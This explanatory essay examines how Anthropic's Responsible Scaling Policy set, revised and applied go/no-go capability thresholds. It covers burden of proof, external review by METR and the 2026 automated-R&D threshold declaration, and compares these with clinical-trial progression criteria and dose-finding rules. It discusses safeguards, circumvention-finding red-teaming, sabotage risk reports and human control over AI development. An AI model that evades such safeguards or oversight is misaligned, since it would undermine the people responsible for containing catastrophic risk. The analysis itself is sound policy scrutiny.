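Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies structured as staged programmes. These policies name capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company says it will strengthen its safeguards. Full testing for such an ability takes experts weeks, so the company first runs quicker tests to find out whether a model needs the full testing.

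Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In its post introducing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Laws in California and New York, and codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act, have since begun to require developers to publish such documents. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, so outsiders can trace how a single go or no-go rule changed over several revisions.

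### The stages in the 2025 policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), testing began with a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model qualified if its results on automated tests in risky subjects had improved by the equivalent of a fourfold increase in "effective compute", or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had built up since the last full test. Otherwise the model needed no more tests, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could still order them.

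Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the increase in training compute that would have produced it. If a new model performs as well as the old one would have with four times the training compute, effective compute has increased fourfold, whether the gain came from a larger training run or better methods. Anthropic called the measure an open research question. It counted later improvements in calendar months because it had no way to measure their effect.

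Comparing each new model with the last fully tested one prevents a developer from avoiding the full test by moving in small steps. Suppose a company fully tests one model and then builds three more, each with 1.8 times the effective compute of the one before. Each step is well below the fourfold threshold, but the third model has 5.8 times the effective compute of the tested one, so it needs a full test. If the company compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, it could continue this way indefinitely without another full test. A fourfold increase means only that the old results no longer cover the new model, not that the new model is dangerous.

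Anthropic had an even simpler screen for the ability to do AI research. It checked whether a model could complete, on its own, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that failed could hardly do a researcher's whole job, so Anthropic accepted failure as sufficient to rule out both of its thresholds for AI research. If a model succeeded, Anthropic would begin testing for the thresholds themselves and aim to have stronger security nearly ready, although success did not mean that the model had reached either threshold.

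In the comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in the techniques outsiders could use to improve it. It had to identify the most likely ways to cause harm with the model and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to forecast informally how much the scores would rise before the next comprehensive assessment. The process, including the decision, was supposed to take about a month.

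| Stage | Trigger | Next stage | Who decides | If the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Routine tests of new and existing models | Comprehensive assessment, if the model is notably more capable | The numerical criteria, or the Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer may order the comprehensive assessment |
| Comprehensive assessment | A fourfold gain in effective compute, six months of other improvements, or the officer's order | Capability decision | Anthropic's staff write a report with recommendations | The report cannot make the case for keeping the existing safeguards |
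| Capability decision | The finished report | None if the model is far enough below every threshold, otherwise a safeguards assessment | The chief executive and the officer | Anthropic treats the model as over the threshold |
| Safeguards assessment | A model over a threshold, or not shown to be below it | Deployment and further training | The chief executive and the officer | Anthropic restricts deployment and further training |

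The last row contained a stop rule. If Anthropic could not put the stronger safeguards in place at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as switching to a weaker model for one subject. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harshest of these steps.

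Both people who made the decisions worked for the company. Before deploying a model, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, about their decision, but the procedure gave neither a vote.

### Why failing to rule out a danger was enough

In the transcript table, a grader with an unclear result is repaired and tested again. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, by contrast, if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

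An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a model is dangerous if it can complete at least half of all tasks of a certain kind, and the company tests it on 20 of them. One company strengthens its safeguards unless it has ruled out the danger. It accepts a score as safe only if a model exactly at the threshold would score that low or lower at most 5 per cent of the time, which means 5 successes or fewer. Another company strengthens its safeguards only if it has equally strong evidence of danger, which takes 15 successes or more.

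| True share of tasks the model can do | Safeguards if the company acts unless it can rule out danger | Safeguards if the company waits for proof |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 58.4% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 87.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 12.6% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 41.6% |

A model that can do 60 per cent of the tasks is above the threshold, but the company that waits for proof would fail to strengthen its safeguards seven times out of eight. The cautious company almost never makes that mistake, but it often adds safeguards it doesn't need. For example, it would strengthen them more than half the time for a model that can do only 30 per cent of the tasks.

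Larger tests make unnecessary safeguards less likely. With 100 tasks, the cautious company can accept up to 41 successes, and a model with a true rate of 30 per cent would avoid the unnecessary safeguards about 99 per cent of the time. A developer under this rule therefore has a reason to pay for more testing, because it must add safeguards when the results are uncertain. If the rule instead required proof of danger, weak tests would make it easier for the developer to avoid adding safeguards.

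A low score can also reflect poor testing. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, testers had to assume that someone might steal a model or break through its restrictions. They had to test versions without the safety training that makes a model refuse, and consider the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker would have. In a 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low (Anthropic, 2026).

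The case for acting on a mere possibility depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold, L the loss that the safeguards would prevent in that case, and C the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if

p × L > C

If safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, the company should act whenever p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 2 per cent. That is far below the level at which anyone would say a test had found the model dangerous. If the safeguards cost 25 units, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A rule that treats doubt as danger is therefore easy to keep when safeguards cost little, but becomes very hard to keep as their cost rises.

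Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it activated its stronger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for Claude Opus 4. These are required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They included classifiers, programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic describes its general approach to such cases as precautionary, because some models had clearly approached its thresholds and it was unsure whether they had passed them.

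Anthropic later reported that it had been able to adopt ASL-3 at reasonable cost, which fits the arithmetic above. It had also made the standard slightly easier to meet in the same month that it had to meet it. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, when every Anthropic model was still under the weaker ASL-2 measures. Under this version, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the main weapons threat came from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model would add little to it.

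### When every model passes the cheap test

A quick test helps developers decide which models need further testing only while some models fail it. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It therefore can't argue strongly that a new model poses little risk. But the passes aren't strong evidence of high risk either, because a model may know the right answers and still be of little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

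In effect, the quick tests now lead to the expensive stage for every new model. Anthropic supported one study of this kind, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial of novices, and found the results ambiguous. It adds that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

Harder quick tests would help only for a while, because nobody has established well enough how a score on a quick biology test relates to what a novice can do with the model's help. If calibration showed that a score of 80 per cent reliably went with a small effect in the laboratory, a developer could rely on the test for the next few models. Without that link, the developer has to run a new trial for each model or act without knowing how much the model helps novices.

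According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 2.0 of October 2024 replaced tests specified in advance with an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic's reasons were that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Developers can use any relevant evidence in an argument, including evidence that nobody foresaw. But nobody can calculate the argument's operating characteristic, because nobody knows how often a chief executive and a scaling officer will accept a weak case for safety. The change may have made individual decisions better informed, but it made them harder for outsiders to check.

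The same revision removed a fixed safety margin. Under the first policy, a model that passed its tests was expected to stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. Full tests were due after every fourfold increase, so this buffer left some room for error. Anthropic found that it could not predict performance well enough to set such a buffer with confidence, and it switched to informal forecasts.

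Some of the changes followed lapses. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reports that it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that the tests in one subject had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. The delay was trivial and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, but by doubling the interval after missing the deadline, the company changed the rule in its own favour, even if the longer interval produces better tests.

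By early 2026, the difficulty had also arisen in AI research. One threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched the previous model, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable successor, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that day. In practice, this met the requirement for models over the threshold without Anthropic having to decide whether Opus 4.6 was over it.

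### What version 3 changed

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. In version 2.2, it had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

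Anthropic gives three reasons. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, so reaching one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, it might be impossible for one company to provide the safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which describes the highest of RAND's security levels as not currently achievable and likely to need help from national security agencies.

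The third reason is the most important. Version 2.2 already dealt with ambiguity by treating the model as over the threshold, and Anthropic found this manageable for Claude Opus 4, so ambiguity alone does not require a weaker rule. But if nobody can yet build the necessary safeguards, the company might have to stop because of a danger that it could neither confirm nor exclude. Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

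That argument depends on facts that are hard to establish, such as how much a pause by one leading company would influence its rivals or lawmakers. It also has an obvious weakness as a defence of changing a promise, because the old rule mattered most in the cases where it would be hardest to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it when it expected those cases to arrive. In its favour, the company made the change openly and before it had declared any model to be over the higher thresholds. It could instead have defined the future safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, an option it mentions and rejects as contrary to the policy's purpose.

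Anthropic's own account also contains evidence in favour of hard requirements. The company credits its old policy with forcing it to develop better safeguards, and says it built its increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3. Under version 3, much of that pressure is supposed to come from a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals on which the company reports its progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways round its biological safeguards, on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The target was to match or exceed what all the participants in its public reward programme could find together. Anthropic had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and planned to assess the result itself.

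Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, most of the firm commitments are about procedure. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. It must also produce an analysis within 30 days of recognising that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, and an outside organisation checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

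The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. They need explicit approval from the board and the Trust only if their case relies largely on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The company also keeps the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse that it adopted as a precaution in 2025.

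Version 3.4 still contains commitments to delay development, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument but it cannot yet do so itself. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, but does not promise one.

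These conditions reverse the effect of uncertainty. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards if it did not know whether a model was safe, and to restrict the model if it could not strengthen them. Under version 3.4, the commitment to delay does not apply if Anthropic does not know how close its competitors are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information, and that will probably be the usual situation because companies keep unreleased models secret.

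### When outsiders must review the decision

Version 3.4 requires external review only when the Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and development (R&D). The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can find that the omissions are serious enough to meet the second condition. The Trust may also request a review at any time.

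Reviewers must know how evaluations can mislead and must have reasons to be candid. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals who carry out the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers see the whole report, except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect legal rights, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable, but they cannot block a model.

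Before the conditions held, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, the private version of its August 2026 report and a large amount of other internal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though the companies it works with give it free access to their models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold for automated R&D, though Anthropic had not declared it crossed.

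### A threshold at twice the normal pace

That threshold has changed several times. It is meant to mark the point at which AI systems begin to speed up AI research so much that each generation helps produce the next one faster.

| Version | What counts as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | A model can dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
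| 3.1 (April 2026) | Progress in AI capabilities doubles; doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Progress is at twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI, and the trend points to further acceleration |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) called its wording a working definition. Under version 3.4, a company would also reach the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The doubling test has been harder to define. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress triples both computing power and the efficiency of the methods, for a ninefold increase altogether. Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

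The July revision settled a case that the earlier wording had left open, in which AI tools greatly speed up progress but other obstacles slow it by the same amount, so the overall pace stays constant. Anthropic decided that this case does not meet the threshold, because a steady pace need not lead to a runaway one. The reasoning is sensible, but the decision makes the threshold harder to reach, and it took effect a week before the date to which METR's judgement applies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the change. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has proved difficult to apply.

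In the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) describes how close the August verdict was. Anthropic had reported that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration by a factor of less than 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that progress had not yet crossed the threshold.

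The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty of such measurements. In November, METR published a broader investigation based on 11 weeks of access. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true factor is above 2 is roughly two in five.

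With an estimate like this, the verdict depends almost entirely on the burden of proof. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that progress has doubled or will double. Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic would have had to show that it was far enough below the threshold, which it could not have done with an interval that extends to 2.8. METR's finding that a crossing was plausible would then have been enough to trigger stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 keeps the lower standard of proof for one part of the test, because it need only be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling.

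The choice of measure matters as much as the burden of proof. According to The Indian Express, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Under one possible reading of version 3.0, the threshold would be a doubling of researchers' productivity, which Anthropic would have passed easily on those estimates. Informal estimates by enthusiastic users are poor evidence, but these would have to be too high by a factor of six to change that result.

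The result also depends on which models are included in the calculation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could conclude that the pace had hardly changed. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. That conclusion requires some judgement, because METR's baseline, the rate before October 2025, differs slightly from the policy's.

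Anthropic then reached the same verdict on different grounds. In documents for its stock market listing, it warned on 2 November that it might imminently meet the threshold, and on 10 November it announced that it had. The day before that announcement, it had published a safety document for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner quotes the filing, which bases the determination on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, relaying a Gizmodo report, gives the same account of the two filings.

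If a company can treat a threshold as met when it expects an acceleration, it can prepare in time. Benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research that caused it is over, and Anthropic admitted in its filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic removed METR's account of its forecasts for future models from the published investigation, and did not specify in its filing which models it expects to produce the acceleration, or when.

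Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would help others go faster. He also promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Giving rivals this information could make matters worse, but the redactions also mean that the public has to trust the company's judgement on the evidence that matters most.

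The declaration leaves it unclear whether external review is required. The review rule applies to a report covering a model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming such a model. This could mean that no existing model is "highly capable" and review remains optional. However, Anthropic's plans for this threshold include externally reviewed Risk Reports, with no condition about redactions, and Anthropic intended the threshold to match its definition of a highly capable model. A decision table that named the next action for this result would have prevented the ambiguity.

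In version 2.2, models that reached the threshold for dramatic acceleration required, at minimum, security that could stop theft by states, and Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy such models without the necessary measures. Version 3.4 recommends roughly that standard of security for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to research ambitious security projects, keep central records of all critical AI development and search them for signs of trouble, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish reviewed reports. The two thresholds are worded differently, and the 2025 one applied to what a model could do, so the November declaration might not have triggered it immediately, but the expected models would have triggered it once they existed.

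Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The company's chief executive, Amodei, had raised the safety and security standards that must be met before that training begins, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on choices such as whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He also wants legislation that would require companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model and allow regulators to block one.

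The six-week delay shows that a company can act cautiously when no rule requires it. Because the delay was voluntary, it gives less assurance about the next decision. The policy may also change again. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic is considering an update to keep humans in control of how it develops its most advanced models. The company does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build the next generation without meaningful human oversight.

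## How do medicine, chemical testing and nuclear engineering set such rules?

Anthropic writes its own thresholds, decides when a model has reached them and can change both the thresholds and their consequences. Fields with a longer history of dangerous or expensive tests divide these jobs among more people. British researchers usually agree the rules of a publicly funded trial with its funder. Chemical companies apply a rule that governments negotiated. The owner of a new American reactor may not load fuel until a regulator finds that the plant meets its criteria.

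### Traffic lights in a hearing trial

Many clinical trials begin with a pilot phase. Avery, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*, distinguish an external pilot, a rehearsal whose data are not used in the main trial, from an internal pilot, whose participants are included in the final analysis. An internal pilot shows whether the trial can run as planned, not whether the treatment works, so its criteria mostly concern recruitment, how closely people follow the protocol, and the collection of outcome data.

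Smith, Knappett and colleagues (2024), in *Protocol for a multicentre randomised controlled trial of STeroid Administration Routes*, set out the rules for STARFISH, a British trial that compares tablets, injections into the ear and a combination of the two for people who suddenly lose hearing. It needs 525 participants from about 75 hospital units. The internal pilot lasts nine months, by which time the researchers expected to have 81 participants from at least 36 centres. They fixed these criteria in advance:

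| Measure | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment rate (share of target) | 100% or more | 70–99% | Below 70% |
| Adherence to the assigned treatment | 90% or more | 70–89% | Below 70% |
| Dropout | Below 5% | 5–10% | Above 10% |
| What follows | If all three are green, continue with the protocol unchanged | If any is amber, review what changes could improve it | If any is red, discuss with the steering committee and the funder whether the trial is feasible |

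Only a green result settles what happens next, since an amber result leads to a review, which may change nothing, and a red result leads to a discussion. Other trials are stricter. In the protocol for *Home-based Extended Rehabilitation for Older people (HERO)*, a red result means the pilot will not progress to the main study. An amber result requires a rescue plan, which the steering committee must approve before it goes to the funder.

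The STARFISH limit of 10 per cent dropout appears to come from the trial's sample size. The statistical calculation gave 471 participants, and the researchers raised this to 525 to allow for losing 10 per cent of them, so higher dropout would leave the trial too small. Chance has more effect on the green limit of 5 per cent. If the true dropout rate is 4 per cent, a pilot with 81 participants will still lose five or more, and so miss green, about 22 per cent of the time. *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* warns against definitive thresholds for this reason and notes the growing use of traffic-light systems instead.

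Recruitment turned out to be the difficulty. The STARFISH trial's *STARFISH Newsletter* (2024) for March reported 42 open centres, more than the 36 expected, but only 40 participants. Of the 41 centres it lists, 23 had not yet recruited anyone, although several of those had opened only weeks before. The published criteria apply "at nine months" but do not define when the nine months begin. Counted from 21 June 2023, when the first centres opened, they ended in late March. March was the trial's best month, with 18 new participants, so the count at the gate was between 40 and 58. A count of 56 or fewer is red and 57 or 58 is amber, so the result may have depended on the day of the count.

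The trial continued. In December 2024, the *STARFISH Newsletter* (2024) reported 132 participants and slower recruitment than expected, and announced that the funder, the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), had extended the trial. The researchers had planned to recruit for 18 months. By spring 2026, they had 246 participants and thought they would probably need until January 2028 (*STARFISH Newsletter*, 2026). To meet even that date, they would have to recruit about 13 participants a month, compared with fewer than 8 a month since December 2024.

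Even if the trial had met its pilot target of 81 participants in nine months, it would have needed another 444 in the remaining nine, or 49 a month, and it had recruited at most 18 in any month so far. It could therefore have met the target and still run years late. Continuing may nonetheless be the right decision, because the question matters to patients and the participants already recruited count towards the answer. But in this case slow recruitment led to the trial getting more time and money instead of being stopped.

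Researchers sometimes revise the target itself. Avery and colleagues describe By-Band-Sleeve, a trial of three operations for severe obesity. The team expected 60 per cent of referred patients to be eligible and 30 per cent of those to join, rising to 50 per cent after 18 months. In the pilot, 74 per cent were eligible but fewer than expected joined. The team lowered the expected rates of joining to 20 and 45 per cent, and the trial went ahead. The pilot served its purpose by providing more realistic figures, but the trial did not meet its original recruitment criterion.

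A completed table can also show what its planners failed to foresee. *Hospital-based caregiver intervention for people following hip fracture surgery (HIP HELPER)* reports the results of a feasibility trial against five criteria. Of the eligible patients, 11 per cent agreed to take part, below the red limit of 20 per cent. The share who received the complete intervention was 48 per cent, below the red limit of 50 per cent, and the researchers note that COVID-19 had limited it. Both results are red, but the second is much weaker evidence that a larger trial would fail. The researchers could not judge whether caregivers used the programme at home because they had too few of the caregivers' logs, and none of the table's three colours covered missing data.

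### What British trials write into their criteria

Herbert, Julious and Goodacre (2019), in *Progression criteria in trials with an internal pilot*, audited trials that the NIHR's Health Technology Assessment programme agreed to fund between 2012 and 2016. They identified 242 studies, of which 134 were individually randomised trials with a protocol they could examine. Of these, 97 planned an internal pilot. The protocols for 87 of those stated criteria for moving on to the main trial, and the other 10 did not.

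| Recruitment target given as | Stop or go | Red, amber, green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 39 | 18 | 57 |
| Rate | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Both | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 58 | 29 | 87 |

Among trials with stated criteria, 2 of the 17 approved in 2015 used traffic lights, compared with 16 of the 26 approved in 2016. The share using rates rose from 35 to 42 per cent. Avery and colleagues prefer a recruitment rate per centre per month to a target number because hospitals often open late, and a missed target doesn't show whether too few centres opened or the open ones recruited too slowly. Herbert and colleagues add a check that the rate achieved in the pilot, multiplied by the number of centres and months in the whole trial, gives the full sample.

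Pilot recruitment targets varied widely, from 20 to 1,165 patients, with a median of 100, and from 2.3 to 50 per cent of the full sample. Pilots took up between 9 and 69 per cent of the planned recruitment period. Researchers typically aimed to recruit about a fifth of participants in the first third of that period, which allows for centres that open late. STARFISH's target was 15 per cent in the first half. Some of this variation is reasonable because rare and common diseases need different targets, but Herbert and colleagues want researchers to justify their targets, especially low ones.

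Even recommended examples have weaknesses. EASI-SWITCH, a trial of antibiotics for cancer patients with a serious infection, would continue without major changes if it reached 75 per cent of its recruitment target. Herbert and colleagues point out that it could then end up with a sample too small to answer its question. The rule's middle category is more useful because it includes the remedy, which is to add centres.

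Prepare for Kidney Care, a trial in people with advanced kidney disease, has separate criteria for the number of centres and the recruitment rate at each centre. Green, the "go" result, begins at 14 of 16 centres and about 85 per cent of the planned rate. A trial that only just reached green on both would recruit about 74 per cent of the planned number (0.875 × 0.85). A table with several measures therefore needs a check on the combined effect when every result only just passes.

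The choice of pilot centres can also make a target too easy to meet. Researchers often begin at their own hospitals, where staff are keen and contracts are simpler, and then find that other centres recruit more slowly. Avery and colleagues recommend a mixture of centres and cite VIOLET, a lung cancer surgery trial whose five pilot centres were deliberately chosen to have different levels of research experience. A laboratory makes the same mistake if it pilots a grader on the transcripts its developers know best.

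The audit covers only what researchers wrote in their protocols, and there is little information about what they did when the results arrived. Avery and colleagues searched 309 publications and found only 11 trials with an internal pilot, and reports often gave few details of how the researchers had developed or used the criteria. A review of external pilots, *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial*, found that only 12 of 160 publications reported who had decided on the criteria. Clinical researchers have a well-developed custom of setting go or no-go rules in advance, but this literature gives little idea of how often those rules stop a trial.

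### A dose for every count

Researchers testing a new cancer drug for the first time have to find the highest dose patients can tolerate. They treat a few patients, count how many have a dose-limiting toxicity (a reaction serious enough to count against the dose), and raise, keep or lower the dose for the next few. The Bayesian optimal interval (BOIN) design gives an action for every possible count. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designated it fit for purpose in 2021.

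As Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, explain, clinicians and statisticians first agree on a target toxicity rate φ, the size of each group of patients and the largest number the trial may treat. They also choose a rate φ₁ that would make the dose too weak and a rate φ₂ that would make it too toxic. The default values are 0.6 and 1.4 times the target. Two boundaries follow:

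λₑ = ln[(1 − φ₁) / (1 − φ)] ÷ ln[φ(1 − φ₁) / (φ₁(1 − φ))]

λd = ln[(1 − φ) / (1 − φ₂)] ÷ ln[φ₂(1 − φ) / (φ(1 − φ₂))]

For a target of 30 per cent, φ₁ is 0.18 and φ₂ is 0.42, so

λₑ = ln(0.82/0.70) ÷ ln(0.246/0.126) = 0.236

λd = ln(0.70/0.58) ÷ ln(0.294/0.174) = 0.358

The researchers raise the dose if the observed rate is at or below 23.6 per cent, lower it if the rate is above 35.8 per cent and otherwise leave the dose unchanged. Each boundary is an observed rate that is equally likely under two true rates, which are 18 and 30 per cent for the lower boundary and 30 and 42 per cent for the upper one.

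A separate safety rule applies once at least three patients have received a dose. If the probability that its true toxicity rate exceeds the target is above 95 per cent, the trial drops that dose and all higher ones. The calculation begins by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. Together, the rules give this table:

| Patients with a toxic reaction | Out of 3 treated | Out of 6 treated |
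|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raise | Raise |
| 1 | Keep | Raise |
| 2 | Lower | Keep |
| 3 | Lower, and drop this dose | Lower |
| 4 or more | – | Lower, and drop this dose |

*Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial* uses the same boundaries and works through the cases of one and two reactions in six patients. If one of the first three patients has a reaction, the observed rate is 33 per cent, so the next three receive the same dose. If none of those three reacts, the rate falls to 1 in 6, or 17 per cent, and the dose goes up. If one reacts, the rate is still 33 per cent and the dose stays the same. If two react, the rate is 50 per cent and the dose comes down. If all three react, investigators abandon the dose.

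Single decisions under this rule are often wrong. If the true toxicity rate is exactly on target, a group of three patients will lead to "keep" 44 per cent of the time, "raise" 34 per cent and "lower" 22 per cent. These errors are acceptable because results from the next group of patients can reverse each decision. At the end, the researchers smooth the observed rates so that the estimated rate never falls as the dose rises, then choose the dose whose rate is closest to the target. A go or no-go rule for a large calibration study needs lower error rates, because a laboratory can't recover the money spent after a wrong "go".

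The table also assumes that each group's results are complete. An extension called TITE-BOIN, designed for reactions that appear late, lets the trial continue while some results are pending but suspends enrolment when more than half of the patients at the current dose still have unknown outcomes. It therefore specifies what to do when data are missing, which the hip fracture table did not.

A rule can specify a decision for every possible number of dose-limiting toxicities and still leave out relevant information. In *Dalpiciclib plus chidamide in HR + /HER2−advanced breast cancer*, one of four patients on the highest dose had a dose-limiting toxicity. This rate of 25 per cent was below the trial's 26 per cent boundary, so the count alone would have allowed a higher dose. But side effects had interrupted treatment for all four patients within the first two cycles. The researchers also considered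 the wider safety profile and early signs of benefit.

A single go or no-go verdict may also be too coarse when several next steps are possible. Pan (2026), in *Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)*, proposes a separate rule for each study that a team might run after an early cancer trial, such as treating more patients of the same kind, starting a randomised comparison or moving to newly diagnosed patients. He set each rule to limit what he calls false advance and false discard, then froze it and checked it in new simulations. In one scenario, 55 per cent of patients responded to the drug but 35 per cent had serious toxicity. Of the simulated trials in this scenario that met the basic requirements, about 60 per cent supported only enrolling more patients of the same kind. The framework is a proposal tested on simulated data, but the same idea applies to graders, where a pilot might justify another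 200 expert labels without justifying 5,000.

### A futility rule and two Alzheimer's trials

On 21 March 2019, the drug company Biogen and its partner Eisai stopped two trials of aducanumab, an antibody being tested as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. The trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, had the same design and about 3,300 participants in total. Each compared a low dose and a high dose with a placebo over 18 months.

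Biogen planned to estimate, once about half the participants had had time to finish, whether its trials still had a reasonable chance of success. This futility analysis used conditional power, which is the probability of a significant final result given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining data. The threshold for futility was 20 per cent. An independent committee monitored the trials, and the analysis indicated that they would probably fail.

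The assumption about the remaining data decided the outcome. If a fraction t of the data has arrived and the standardised difference so far is Z, the conditional power is

P(success) = 1 − Φ[(1.96 − Z√t − θ(1 − t)) / √(1 − t)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and θ is the standardised difference expected by the end if the assumed effect is the true one. Biogen's plan pooled the two trials to estimate the effect in future patients, which makes sense if two identical trials are measuring the same thing.

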